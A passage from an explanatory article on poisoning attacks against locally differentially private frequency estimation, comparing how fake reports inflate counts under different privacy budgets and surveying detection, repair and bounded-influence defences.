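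If the developer can't collect the data again, the last option is to repair the estimates. The Norm-Sub adjustment described earlier performed about as well as a method designed for manipulated data. Li and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit comes from requiring non-negative counts with the correct total. But this offers little help with rare pairs. When false reports inflate some counts, Norm-Sub subtracts more from all of them, and under a strong attack it may reduce every other count to zero, which would remove the real complaints from the list and leave the false pairs.

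### Stronger privacy leaves more room for manipulation

A smaller ε gives each false report more weight and increases the noise that can hide it. The table shows both effects for a rare pair with a million users and OUE. A developer might reasonably attribute the increase in the last column to chance, because it equals two standard deviations of ordinary noise.

| ε | Holders added by one false report | Increase that could pass as noise (users) |
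|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.1 | 7,920 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 3,840 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1,700 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 550 |

The experimental results on detection are less consistent. With GRR, Li and colleagues' check on the totals was 88% to 95% accurate at ε = 0.1 on two of the datasets and 100% accurate at ε = 0.5 and above. With OUE, when 10% of users were fake, its accuracy was the same at every ε they tested. Their analysis suggests that a small attack can be harder to notice at a large ε because it changes the results less.

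Splitting a budget over many reports causes the same problem. At ε = 0.1, one false report adds about 21 holders to that week's count. Having each user report one randomly chosen judgement therefore limits both manipulation and noise, provided the server accepts only one report per account.

### Limiting what a device can send

Zhao and colleagues argue that attackers can adapt to avoid detection and repair, so a protocol should limit the damage any report can do. In their method, the server sends each device a random row of bits, which the device uses to combine all the user's items into one number. The device cuts off extreme values and randomises the result, and the server corrects for the cut-off. Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on the extra error that false reports can cause, whatever strategy the attacker uses. In their experiments, that error grew much more slowly than in older methods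 as the number of false users rose.

Cheu and colleagues recommend enforcing the randomisation. For example, software attestation lets a server check that a device is running the approved program, and cryptographic protocols can force the device to draw its noise from the correct distribution. With these checks, a user could still give a false answer, but it would count as only one person's answer.

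Methods that need less noise, such as shuffling, can also give each message less influence, though this depends on the design. Li and colleagues tested their 2026 shuffle protocol for numerical data against older protocols. With 5% of users compromised, the older protocols failed to resist manipulation at ε = 0.04 or below.

These checks cannot show whether an answer is sincere. If 200 people agreed to tell their devices that they disliked the medical advice, approved software would still randomise their answers correctly, and the expected count would double from 200 to 400.
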